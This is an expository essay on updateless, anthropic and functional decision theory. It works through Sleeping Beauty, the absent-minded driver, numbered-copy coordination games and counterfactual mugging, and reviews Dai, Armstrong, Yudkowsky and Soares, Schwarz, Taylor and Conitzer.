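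Carlsmith agreed that someone who worries about dynamic inconsistency can use an updateless theory to choose, but he thought she would still want to know whether the universe is infinite or whether humanity is likely to die out soon. In the previous part of the same series, he gave the example of a halfer in the Sleeping Beauty problem who cares about all her wakings. She may refuse to bet on heads at even odds, because on tails she would lose twice. She can still be no more surprised to see heads than tails when she leaves the room, because her expectations are only about what she herself will see.

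He also considered the reply that expecting is itself a kind of bet, since each waking Beauty will be pleased if she was right and should want her other self to be pleased too. A scoring rule can test this. Suppose that at each waking she states a probability q for heads, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the side that came up. If she cares about her average score per waking, she should maximise ½ log q + ½ log(1 − q), which gives q = 1/2. If she cares about her total score, tails counts twice, which gives q = 1/3. So even if we treat beliefs as bets, her belief about the coin still depends on whether she adds or averages her scores.

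*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to this dependence, holding that beliefs are a basic part of an agent and should not change with her decision theory or her concern for others. The paper also argues that it is inconsistent to choose a prior because it is simple or plausible, but to choose a rule for updating it only by the decisions the rule leads to. Dai could accept this second point, since he was prepared to treat the prior as a matter of values too.

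A defender of UDT1 can reply to the first objection that the agent's weights don't depend on its altruism. T1 has a weight of 1/2 whether the agent adds or averages, and only the amount it will pay for the experiment changes. But those weights can't be the agent's beliefs about which theory is true. Suppose the physicists do the experiment and it rules out T1. A UDT1 agent that sees the result will act as though T2 is true, because its choice on seeing that result makes a difference only in T2 worlds. T1 still has a weight of 1/2, so the probability of T1 given the result must be a different number, and UDT1 has no rule for finding it.

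## What later theories kept of the anthropic argument

UDT1 had no rule for belief, but Dai expected it to choose well. In "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy", a LessWrong post of 19 February 2010, he described a simple game that it loses.

### Two copies with numbers

Omega has copied you and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10. If they choose the same one, neither gets anything.

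Suppose your number is 1. UDT1 takes the input "1" and works out what each output implies, including what it implies about copy 2's output. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth $10, so UDT1 may as well return A. But copy 2 reasons the same way about the input "2" and also returns A, so neither copy gets anything.

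Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares complete policies. With two inputs and two outputs there are four:

| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so UDT1.1 picks whichever comes first on its list. Both copies run the same program with the same list, so both pick the policy in the third row, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B.

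The repair works only because the copies have different numbers. Without the numbers, both copies would have the same input, and every deterministic policy would make them choose the same option. At best, they could each toss a coin, which would make them choose differently half the time and give an average payoff of $5.

Each copy also knows from his number which one he is, so Dai's example involves no self-locating uncertainty even though it is about copies. LessWrong's reference page gives a version with no copies. An agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats its answer on heads as no guide to its answer on tails, and thinks it more than 2/3 likely that it would ask for $10 on tails. Asking for $10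 on heads then looks better than asking for $20. If it thinks the same way on tails, it gets $10 whichever side comes up. UDT1.1 compares the four policies and always asks for $20.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a note from 2011, wrote the two versions in the same notation. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition gives each list of execution histories E a probability M(X, Y, E) if the agent returns Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is the sum of M(X, Y, E) U(E) over all the lists, as in Dai's post. In UDT1.1 the intuition takes a whole policy f instead of an input and an output, and the formula becomes

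EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X). Since the choice of f* does not depend on X, the agent can find f* before it receives any input and then look up its answer. But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs. An agent with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible inputs, so even if it only answers yes or no, it has 2 to the power of about a million policies to compare.

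UDT therefore dropped updating six months before it had agents choose whole policies. Dai wrote in February 2010 that he had often described UDT1 as finding the best policy, and had assumed that choosing each output separately would give the same result. Nesov had recommended choosing a whole strategy in June 2009, in the thread about the vaccine buttons, but Yudkowsky soon praised Dai's version because it "makes the correct decision locally" and doesn't need to choose a strategy once and for all. The game with the numbers shows that an agent sometimes does need to choose a whole strategy.

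The two versions agree in the puzzles that led Dai to UDT. Usually everyone whose answer matters has the same input, as in the copying experiment, so choosing an output is the same as choosing a policy. The versions also agree when the inputs differ but each choice adds its own gain or loss, as when the researchers tell Beauty the day before selling her a ticket. But in the numbered game, choosing A is worth $10 or nothing depending on what the other copy does, so it has no separate value. In 2024 a LessWrong member writing as Diffractor looked for a general condition under which one player's effect doesn't depend on the others, so that an agent could go back to choosing single actions.

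McAllister doubted that the game required a new theory. In a discussion on LessWrong, he pointed out that UDT1 wins if it has the right mathematical intuition. Suppose the intuition predicts that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, whatever the other one does. Copy 1 then calculates that A is worth $10 and B nothing, and copy 2 calculates the reverse. Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had found the winning strategies first and then credited the intuition with knowing them. I side with neither on the formal point, but Nesov's complaint is fair as a matter of design, because the intuition has to work out consequences for every world program, and nothing in this one determines which copy will choose A.

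Comparing whole policies solves the game because both copies have the same program and preferences. Reasoning about how their choices are connected had failed even between these two copies. This worried Dai, because many people hoped that such reasoning would also let agents with different programs and aims reach fair agreements. Dai thought that the general problem might have no solution of this kind, and that someone might first have to specify a fair way of merging preferences.

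### Armstrong's three principles

Anthropic decision theory (ADT), which Armstrong first proposed in 2011, stays closer to the original puzzles. Armstrong's revised account, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), begins by asking whether Sleeping Beauty needs a probability for heads at all. The usual reasons for having probabilities don't settle which one she should have. As in the debate of 1997, long-run frequencies depend on what you count, and Dutch book arguments depend on how much the copies value each other's money. A well-calibrated person who says 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but that could mean half the wakings or half the runs of the experiment. Armstrong considered the failure of Dutch book arguments one of the best reasons to think probability is the wrong tool here.

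ADT therefore uses only what halfers and thirders agree on, such as the fairness of the coin, the agent's utility function and the fact that identical copies will choose alike. Armstrong added three principles, starting with the one he found most intuitive:

1. *Anthropic diachronic consistency*: an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
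2. *Irrelevant outside details*: if identical agents face the same choices with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide in the same way, however the problem arose.
3. *Irrelevant inside details*: if two problems offer the same possible combinations of decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide in the same way in both.

The first principle is enough to solve the standard Sleeping Beauty problem if Beauty cares about some cause, or about the total or average welfare of her copies. On Sunday she works out the best price for a ticket that pays out on tails and commits her later selves to it. A person could do this by putting money in escrow or making a public promise.

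In another version of the puzzle, a machine creates one or two women and there is no Sunday self to make the commitment. The second principle covers this version by treating the women as if an earlier Beauty had existed. Armstrong supported it by imagining that Beauty takes an extra drug that removes her memories from before Monday. While deciding about the ticket, she should see no reason to buy those memories back.

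Armstrong needs the third principle only for selfish women. Whatever the price of the ticket, a selfish woman who gives no value to worlds without her has exactly half the expected utility of a woman who cares about the total. Halving every utility doesn't change which choice is best, so both should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. Armstrong conceded that a causal decision theorist could reject this principle, because it assumes that the women's decisions are linked. He replied that selfish agents would all benefit if everyone followed it.

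These principles have much of the same effect as refusing to update does in UDT. The first lets Beauty act on her Sunday calculation after she wakes. The second supplies a similar calculation for people who had no earlier chance to make one. The second principle is less secure, because someone might feel bound by a promise she made but not by one an imaginary earlier self would have made.

ADT also explains a strange feature of SSA, whose answers change with the reference class. Suppose Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes Ω people outside the experiment. Buying a tails ticket for x pounds raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails and lowers it by x/(1 + Ω) on heads. These are equal when

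x = (2Ω + 2) / (3Ω + 4).

This is 1/2 with no outsiders and 4/7 with one, and it approaches 2/3 as their number grows. It equals the probability of tails that SSA gives when the reference class contains the same number of outside moments. So the choice of whom to count and the choice of whom to care about have the same effect on her bets. This doesn't tell her which people belong in the population, but that is at least a familiar question in ethics.

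Armstrong treated the Doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose an event X would ensure humanity's survival, and Y is an unrelated event. Each has a probability of 1/2. If X happens, ten times as many people will live in total. Someone who cares about average welfare can choose a ticket that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. The X ticket pays only if the population is large, when a pound adds little to the average. The Y ticket can also pay if the population is small, which makes it five and a half times as valuable to her. She therefore bets as if extinction were likely, even though she gives it the same probability as everyone else.

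### Agents who are not identical

To go beyond identical copies, Armstrong defined a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. Identical prisoners who share a belief reason from it in the same way and make the same choice, so "We will choose alike" is self-confirming for them and "We will choose differently" is not. An ADT agent looks for self-confirming linkings, accepts them with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

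This helps explain why UDT1 fails in the numbered game. If the two copies believe only that their choices will differ, both choose A. The more specific linking "copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B" is self-confirming, but its reverse is too, so the copies still need a way to settle on the same one. UDT1.1 uses the order of its list to do this.

In Armstrong's example, the Beauties care only about a common cause, and each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a ticket at five pence above its face value. If the price is below 2/3 of a pound, or more than five pence above that, they can safely assume that they will decide alike. Between those prices, the assumption would lead a Beauty who values the ticket more to buy it and one who doesn't to refuse, which would make the assumption false. Without the assumption, neither buys in this range, so they still act alike.

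Armstrong didn't claim that ADT is the ideal theory for agents who differ, because they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. Dai had reached a similar problem in 2010. Armstrong described ADT as "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT and functional decision theory, both of which he considered far more general.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) descends from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares presented it to philosophers as an alternative to CDT and EDT. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

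When an agent using functional decision theory imagines her decision function giving a different output, she also imagines changes in everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares called this kind of dependence *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between the answers of two calculators working on the same sum, like Yudkowsky's pair on Mars and Venus. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other.

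Five dilemmas introduce the theory. In the first, two psychological twins each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, but an FDT agent cooperates because her twin will reach the same conclusion. The second dilemma is Newcomb's problem, where FDT also agrees with EDT.

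EDT and FDT give different answers in the third case. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the presence of the lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not depend on what her decision function returns.

In the fourth dilemma, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds you dying in the desert. She will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you would. Dying is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. If she is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, someone who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and someone who wouldn't loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. But once you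 are in the city, paying only loses you $1,000, so CDT and EDT agents refuse, and the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent pays. The last dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares took from Drescher, has the same structure. Both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million.

None of the five dilemmas involves uncertainty about who, where or when you are. The twin dilemma is the closest to Dai's example with copies, but each prisoner knows which twin she is and wants money only for herself. The last two dilemmas support ignoring an observation when you choose, but they rely on a predictor, as counterfactual mugging does.

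Yudkowsky and Soares gave three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the last case. First, CDT and EDT agents would commit to leaving it if warned in advance. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, but a rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. Third, agents who leave the $1,000 nearly always find the million. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the first two arguments are persuasive because of the third. Dai's puzzles also support the first argument, since Beauty and the absent-minded driver can make plans that their later beliefs would lead them to abandon.

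The paper cites Dai's 2009 post among several earlier works with similar ideas. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares said they preferred a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which matters in some dilemmas with several agents but in none of the dilemmas in the paper. Dai declined to sign the paper as a co-author. He later explained that he did not mind people calling FDT a version of UDT, but did not regard it as the best candidate for a correct theory. FDT requires working out what would follow if a mathematical function had an output other than its actual one, and Dai thought conditional probabilities, as in EDT, might be enough.

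Dai also differed from Yudkowsky and Soares about what people would find interesting. In 2009 Dai wrote that people generally saw Newcomb's problem as a curiosity, and that he had too until he read Yudkowsky's posts about cooperation between AIs. He thought anthropic reasoning was much better known, and remembered someone bringing up the Doomsday argument over lunch at Microsoft. Yudkowsky and Soares addressed philosophers who had been arguing about CDT and EDT for decades, mostly using Newcomb's problem.

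### A referee's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, who had analysed the puzzle of the hats, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever learn what you did. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz thought this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

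Schwarz also questioned whether FDT agents do better. They are blackmailed less often than CDT agents, but do worse when it happens. In a comment, he proposed judging a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Defenders of FDT also count how often an agent gets into each problem. This is another form of the dispute about updating, because Schwarz evaluates choices after the agent has learned which problem she is in, while FDT's defenders evaluate them before.

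His first objection doesn't apply to the anthropic puzzles, because Beauty and the absent-minded driver can follow their earlier plans without giving anything up for a possibility they know to be false. On this point the puzzles support planning ahead better than blackmail does, but the support is narrower because they don't show that anyone should pay Omega after seeing tails.

One of Schwarz's own examples comes closer to anthropics. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you would probably not exist, and you prefer a miserable existence to none. So FDT recommends having children, setting aside your observation that you already exist. A commenter objected that the story would lead to an infinite regress if every ancestor had reasoned this way.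 Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that the father *probably* followed FDT.

Another objection to FDT is that it asks the agent to reason from mathematical falsehoods. If her decision function in fact returns A, then "it returns B" is mathematically false, and every statement follows from it. Schwarz asked why the agent couldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who chooses B, which is an ordinary possibility. Someone planning her bets before an experiment can suppose this, but it is harder for a program that knows its own source code, like the one in UDT1.

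Finally, Schwarz proposed another way to get the benefits of FDT, by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, twins serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A CDT agent who counts her twin's years equally with her own does at least as well by staying silent, whatever her twin does. This works for the twins, but not for the copies in the numbered game, who already want the same thing and can still fail to coordinate.

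### Why be updateless?

In the 2009 discussion of the green-room dilemma, Nesov called UDT a "non-solution" because it merely states the requirement of reflective consistency, that an agent shouldn't want to replace its own way of deciding. In his view, UDT looked good only in comparison with theories that fail this requirement. TDT fails it too, but at least offered a practical method, because it could update on a graph of causes. The complaint applies even more to UDT1.1 than to UDT1, because UDT1.1 defines the right act as whatever the best policy prescribes. This definition still has content, since it rules out saying yes in the green room, but it doesn't explain how to calculate M(f, E).

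In the same discussion, Dai wondered why so few people had found the idea. He guessed that most people assumed a fixed human nature, whereas he and Yudkowsky were thinking about an AI that can rewrite itself. Some philosophers working on anthropics might have invented something like UDT and dropped it because no human being could practise it. Another commenter gave a simpler explanation, that the people on these lists and forums had all read the same earlier posts and so combined the same tools. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, but if Dai's is right, the puzzles lead to UDT only if one also asks what kind of agent to build.

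LessWrong's page now starts from dynamic inconsistency instead. Its first example is a person who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but would much rather have the $200 if both dates were a year later. The page describes a UDT agent as one that behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make.

Which commitments an agent will make depends on when it is asked and on the decision theory it starts from. Suppose Omega predicts an agent's answer by scanning its brain. A CDT agent will commit to paying if it is asked before the scan, because the commitment affects what Omega finds. If it is asked after the scan but before the coin lands, it refuses. An EDT agent normally agrees at either time, because its commitment is evidence of what the scan will show. So a CDT agent that makes all the commitments it can today doesn't become a UDT agent.

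Julian Stastny, another LessWrong member, separated this reason for being updateless from three others in "Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT" (November 2023). For the other three, someone might care about worlds she knows are not her own, she might think she could be Omega's simulation, so that paying would bring a reward in the real world, or she might reject all the alternatives to UDT. Stastny wanted reasons that could persuade someone who doesn't already follow UDT, since being updateless usually means doing something that looks bad at the time.

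Agents who rely on different reasons can act differently. A person who relies on commitment has no reason to pay if she first meets Omega after the coin has landed. The women whom the machine creates in Armstrong's puzzle also had no earlier chance to commit, so they need something like his second principle, or a preference for what is best across both results of the coin.

The reasons also differ if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that doesn't know the digit can give each possibility a weight of 1/2, but once it has calculated the digit, it knows that one of them is mathematically impossible. Stastny saw no easy reason to care about the impossible one. The same problem affects anthropic cases, since Yudkowsky's green-room dilemma also depends on a digit of pi. UDT1 does not update on its input, but Dai had no rule for how its mathematical intuition should treat the results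 of its own calculations.

Dai had noticed a related problem in 2009. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly. After the simulation, the second agent knows the first's move, so its own choice no longer seems connected to that move. It defects, and the first agent, foreseeing this, defects too, though both might have done better with less calculation.

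Stastny thought that most of the case for UDT came from anthropics. In his view, theories that update rely on dubious rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and those rules expose people to Dutch books. A commenter replied that you can't avoid the question these rules answer, because to form a belief about which world is real, you need to know how likely you were to exist in each. Stastny's view is closer to Dai's original reasons than anything in the opening dilemmas of FDT. But it is mainly a reason to distrust the alternatives to UDT, and he left the details of the Dutch books for another post.

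Others looked for the limits of being updateless. In September 2023 Dai published the post "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever". In February 2024 Martín Soto argued in "Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems" that an agent must decide in advance which information should affect its later actions. Letting its actions depend on more information helps it respond well in some situations but makes it exploitable in others. The right choice depends on the agent's prior, so no single rule works for every agent.

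Suppose two agents have to divide $10 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each thinks beforehand that the other has an 80% chance of accepting whatever is left. Demanding $7 is then worth $5.60 on average, more than a safe $5. If both commit to demanding $7 and to ignoring anything they later learn about each other, both get nothing.

Yudkowsky told Soto that an updateless agent need never fear information, since it can react to anything it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that agents with different priors may want different reactions and fail to coordinate. He had seen no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would come to share the necessary beliefs. The puzzles that led Dai to UDT are among the easiest cases for it, because Sleeping Beauty and the copies in the green rooms start with the same prior and usually want the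 same things.

The titles of the 2025 and early 2026 posts listed on LessWrong's page mention the limits of Bayesianism, asymmetric games and the pitfalls of building UDT agents. None mentions copies, amnesia or the number of observers, though titles are only a rough guide to content.

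## Whether agents that update can reach the same choices

Sleeping Beauty and the copies in the green rooms can both bet badly after updating. But a bet depends on both a rule for belief and a rule for choosing, so the mistake may come from how an agent combines them. If some combinations always lead to the same choices as the best plan, the puzzles are not a reason to stop updating.

### Four prices for one ticket

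Suppose again that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that costs c dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Judged before the experiment, the best plan is to buy whenever c is below 2/3. On waking, she updates by SIA, or by SSA with only her wakings in the reference class, and then chooses by CDT or EDT. She wants the highest total winnings, and she is certain that she will do the same thing at every waking.

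| Rules for belief and choice | Value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| SIA and CDT | 2/3 × (1 − c) − 1/3 × c | 2/3 |
| SSA and EDT | 1/2 × 2(1 − c) − 1/2 × c | 2/3 |
| SIA and EDT | 2/3 × 2(1 − c) − 1/3 × c | 4/5 |
| SSA and CDT | 1/2 × (1 − c) − 1/2 × c | 1/2 |

A CDT agent counts only the ticket she is being offered now, while an EDT agent counts the gain on tails twice, because if the coin landed tails and she buys now, she also buys at her other waking.

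When Sleeping Beauty decides whether to bet on tails, she should count the extra waking on tails once. With SIA and CDT, she counts it in her credence, which puts the odds on tails at 2 to 1. With SSA and EDT, she counts it in what she stands to win. With SIA and EDT, she counts it in both and bets as though the odds were 4 to 1. If tickets that pay $1 on tails cost 75 cents, she buys them and loses 12.5 cents per experiment on average. With SSA and CDT, she doesn't count it at all and turns down tickets she should buy.

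Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives a game in which double counting leads to the wrong choice. At each waking, Beauty chooses Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left earns 2.5 on average, and always choosing Right earns 2. A thirder who uses EDT counts the two tails wakings in both her credence and her payoff, so she compares 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 for Left with 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3 for Right and chooses Right.

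Briggs's "Putting a Value on Beauty" (2010) used the same mistake to construct a Dutch book, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* retells. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she can accept another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Each bet also includes a few cents to make it attractive. A thirder who uses EDT counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10, which is zero before the extra cents, and accepts. She then loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

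A halfer who uses CDT falls into the opposite trap. On Sunday she bets $15 on tails at even odds, and at each waking she bets $10 on heads at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. She loses $5 either way.

### When the best plan survives

Briggs showed that the two combinations with a price of 2/3 are safe from such traps under certain conditions. Beauty must bet the same way at all wakings she can't tell apart, accepting a bet must tell her nothing about the coin, and the bet must have no effects beyond its own payoff. Both combinations then accept a bet exactly when

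Σ P(w) × N(w) × x(w) > 0,

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w, N(w) is the number of wakings in it, and x(w) is what the bet pays at each of them. The thirder who uses CDT gets the factor N(w) from her beliefs, and the halfer who uses EDT gets it from the consequences. Conitzer reached a related result for games in which every choice adds its own amount to the total. In these games, SIA with CDT always earns the most on average, and SSA with CDT sometimes doesn't. He acknowledged that some other natural class of games might favour halfers.

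*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, proves a more general theorem. It covers an agent that moves through a series of states and sees something in each one, but remembers nothing from earlier. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. The average number of steps must be finite. The absent-minded driver fits this description, and so do Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

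Suppose the agent already follows the policy that is best beforehand. Let n(s) be the average number of times it visits state s, and let Q(s, a) be its expected utility if it takes action a once in s and otherwise keeps to the policy. Now move a small amount of probability, ε, from action b to action a whenever the agent sees observation o. Its expected utility beforehand changes by about

ε × Σ n(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)],

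where the sum covers every state in which the agent sees o. (Changing the action on two visits in the same run only adds terms in ε², which are negligible when ε is small.) SIA gives each of these states a probability proportional to n(s). The sum is therefore positive exactly when a CDT agent that uses SIA would prefer a to b. But if it were positive, the small change would improve the policy, which was supposed to be the best. So the agent never has a reason to switch to another action.

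The driver gets 0 at the first exit, 4 at the second and 1 at the motel. He continues at each junction with probability p, so he visits the first junction once per drive and the second p times on average. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, at the first junction and loses him 3 at the second. Weighted by the number of visits, these add up to 4 − 3p − 3p, or 4 − 6p. This is the slope of his average payoff, 4p − 3p², and it is zero at the best policy, p = 2/3.

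The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and the end of the road 2. Always continuing earns 2. But a driver who expects always to exit believes he is at the first junction and would get nothing by continuing, because he would exit at the second. So he exits and earns 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes the test, because a driver who expects to do this sees both actions as equally good, but it earns an average of 7/8, the lowest of any policy.

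Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer explained why in "Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?" Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate the result in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* A policy passes if and only if no slight shift towards any one action would raise the agent's expected utility as calculated beforehand. That is true at the highest peak of expected utility, but also at a lower peak or the bottom of a valley. Taylor concluded that a UDT agent can be seen as using CDT and SIA, plus some method for finding the best of the policies that pass.

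A commenter on Taylor's post extended the theorem to EDT and SSA, with a reference class containing only observers who have exactly your evidence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls this the minimal reference class. With it, SSA leaves the relative probabilities of two worlds unchanged if someone in each has your evidence. A halfer who uses this class still gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, whereas Lewis raised it to 2/3. She divides each world's probability among her wakings there, but adds the shares back together because her choice applies to all of them. If everyone who chooses has the same evidence, she is therefore comparing whole policies, and only the best one satisfies EDT.

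With more than one observation, a worse policy can pass here too. Suppose two numbered copies get $10 each if both choose A, $5 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If each copy takes it as given that the other will choose B, both choose B. UDT1.1 compares all four policies and has both copies choose A. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly presents both matching combinations as distinct alternatives to choosing the best policy beforehand.

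The updater's test is also hard to apply to observations that the agent would never make under its policy, because the agent has to form beliefs about being in an impossible situation. Taylor avoided this by not scaling the SIA weights to add up to 1. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) cites the problem as a technical reason to judge each choice by its effect on the expected utility calculated beforehand. The paper's main reason is that this standard suits AI systems and teams better, even if forgetfulness means they can change only one choice at a time.

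### Alike in choice but not in evidence

The match between SSA and EDT depends on the assumption that everyone who chooses alike has the same evidence. Conitzer pointed out that an EDT agent's choice can also be evidence about what she does in similar situations that she can tell apart.

This can happen with Beauty's ticket. Suppose that on heads, a second coin decides whether she wakes in a red room or a blue one. On tails, she wakes in a red room one day and a blue room the other, in random order. The colour gives her no useful information, so the best plan is still to pay up to 2/3. If she is a halfer with the minimal reference class and wakes in a red room, she rules out only heads with a blue room, which had probability 1/4. Her probability of tails therefore rises from 1/2 to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. If she also expects to make the same choice in a blue room, EDT doubles her gain on tails,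 and she pays up to 4/5, like the thirder who uses EDT.

Choices can also be only partly connected. Suppose buying now raises the probability that Beauty buys at the other tails waking by r, where r is 0 for a CDT agent and 1 for an EDT agent who is certain to repeat herself. Her highest price is then (2 + 2r) / (3 + 2r) with SIA and (1 + r) / (2 + r) with SSA. At r = 1/2, these are 75 cents and 60 cents, while the best price is 67 cents. To bet correctly, she would need a credence between the halfer's and the thirder's, and she would have to change it whenever she changed her mind about how similar her wakings are.

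An example from Paul Christiano shows how awkward this becomes for ordinary evidence. He gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, and a calculator that is 99% reliable outputs "true". He thinks he should bet at 99 to 1. But suppose many copies of him consult calculators that fail independently, they all bet alike, and he cares about them equally. If the statement is true, 99 times as many copies see "true" as would if it were false. An EDT agent who has already updated to odds of 99 to 1 multiplies by 99 again to account for the number of copies, and bets at 9,801 to 1.

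An EDT agent with the minimal reference class avoids this and bets at 99 to 1. With so many copies, somebody sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so she doesn't update. She gets the right bet, but she still gives the statement a probability of 50% after a reliable calculator has confirmed it. This is strange, and it suggests that she matches UDT only because she barely updates.

Two commenters on Taylor's post nearly agreed about this. The formula for EDT and SSA sets the probability of histories without the current observation to zero. One commenter thought this step was "at best useless busywork" and at worst prevented agents with different observations from coordinating. Without it, and with more realistic beliefs about the other copies, he expected the result to be close to the original UDT. The commenter who had proposed the formula replied that he thought dividing up the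 probabilities was "nonsense" as mathematics and only served to make the formula a version of EDT, since EDT agents traditionally have self-locating beliefs.

The marble version of the green-room dilemma is a hard case for both matching combinations. Copies who wake in identical green rooms have the same evidence, so with the minimal reference class their credence stays at 50%, and under EDT they refuse the joint bet. But twenty people with different memories who draw marbles from a bucket don't share their evidence. Someone who draws green updates to 90%. If she uses EDT and thinks that everyone with a green marble will answer as she does, she accepts the bet. If they all use CDT, they can settle on either answer, while people who use UDT still refuse.

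### Beliefs about being a simulation

The match between SIA and CDT has a different weakness. Taylor's theorem assumes that everything that depends on the agent's policy does so through exact copies that make the choice themselves, but a predictor might not use such copies.

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent may take only the closed box if it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation. If it gives this a probability of 1/2, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). Cooper and colleagues asked whether such beliefs can always lead a CDT agent to accept the best policy, even when nobody is running a simulation. They suggested that if something is certain to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of yourself.

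In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent. Theodora has to choose twice, with amnesia in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, Dorothea gets 0 if it is her and 5 if it is Theodora. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

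F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, and followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea uses SIA to give a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT then accepts three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff |
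|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available and the one in the middle is the worst.

Whether such beliefs exist depends on the shape of F. Simulations can model F exactly only if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If F is continuous, Cooper and colleagues can approximate it with more and more simulations, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the real one. If F is differentiable, they can also assign beliefs that reproduce its slope at the agent's current policy. But if F is discontinuous, as with a predictor that fills the box only for agents who are certain to leave the other one, in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief works. The method also assumes that repeated choices under the same policy are random and independent. Like the driver, the CDT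 agent often needs to be able to randomise.

Within these limits, an updating agent can pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent seeing tails to find out whether it would pay. An agent that sees tails may be the real one in a tails world or the simulated one in a heads world, and these are equally likely under SIA. If it cares about the real agent's money either way, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as under UDT.

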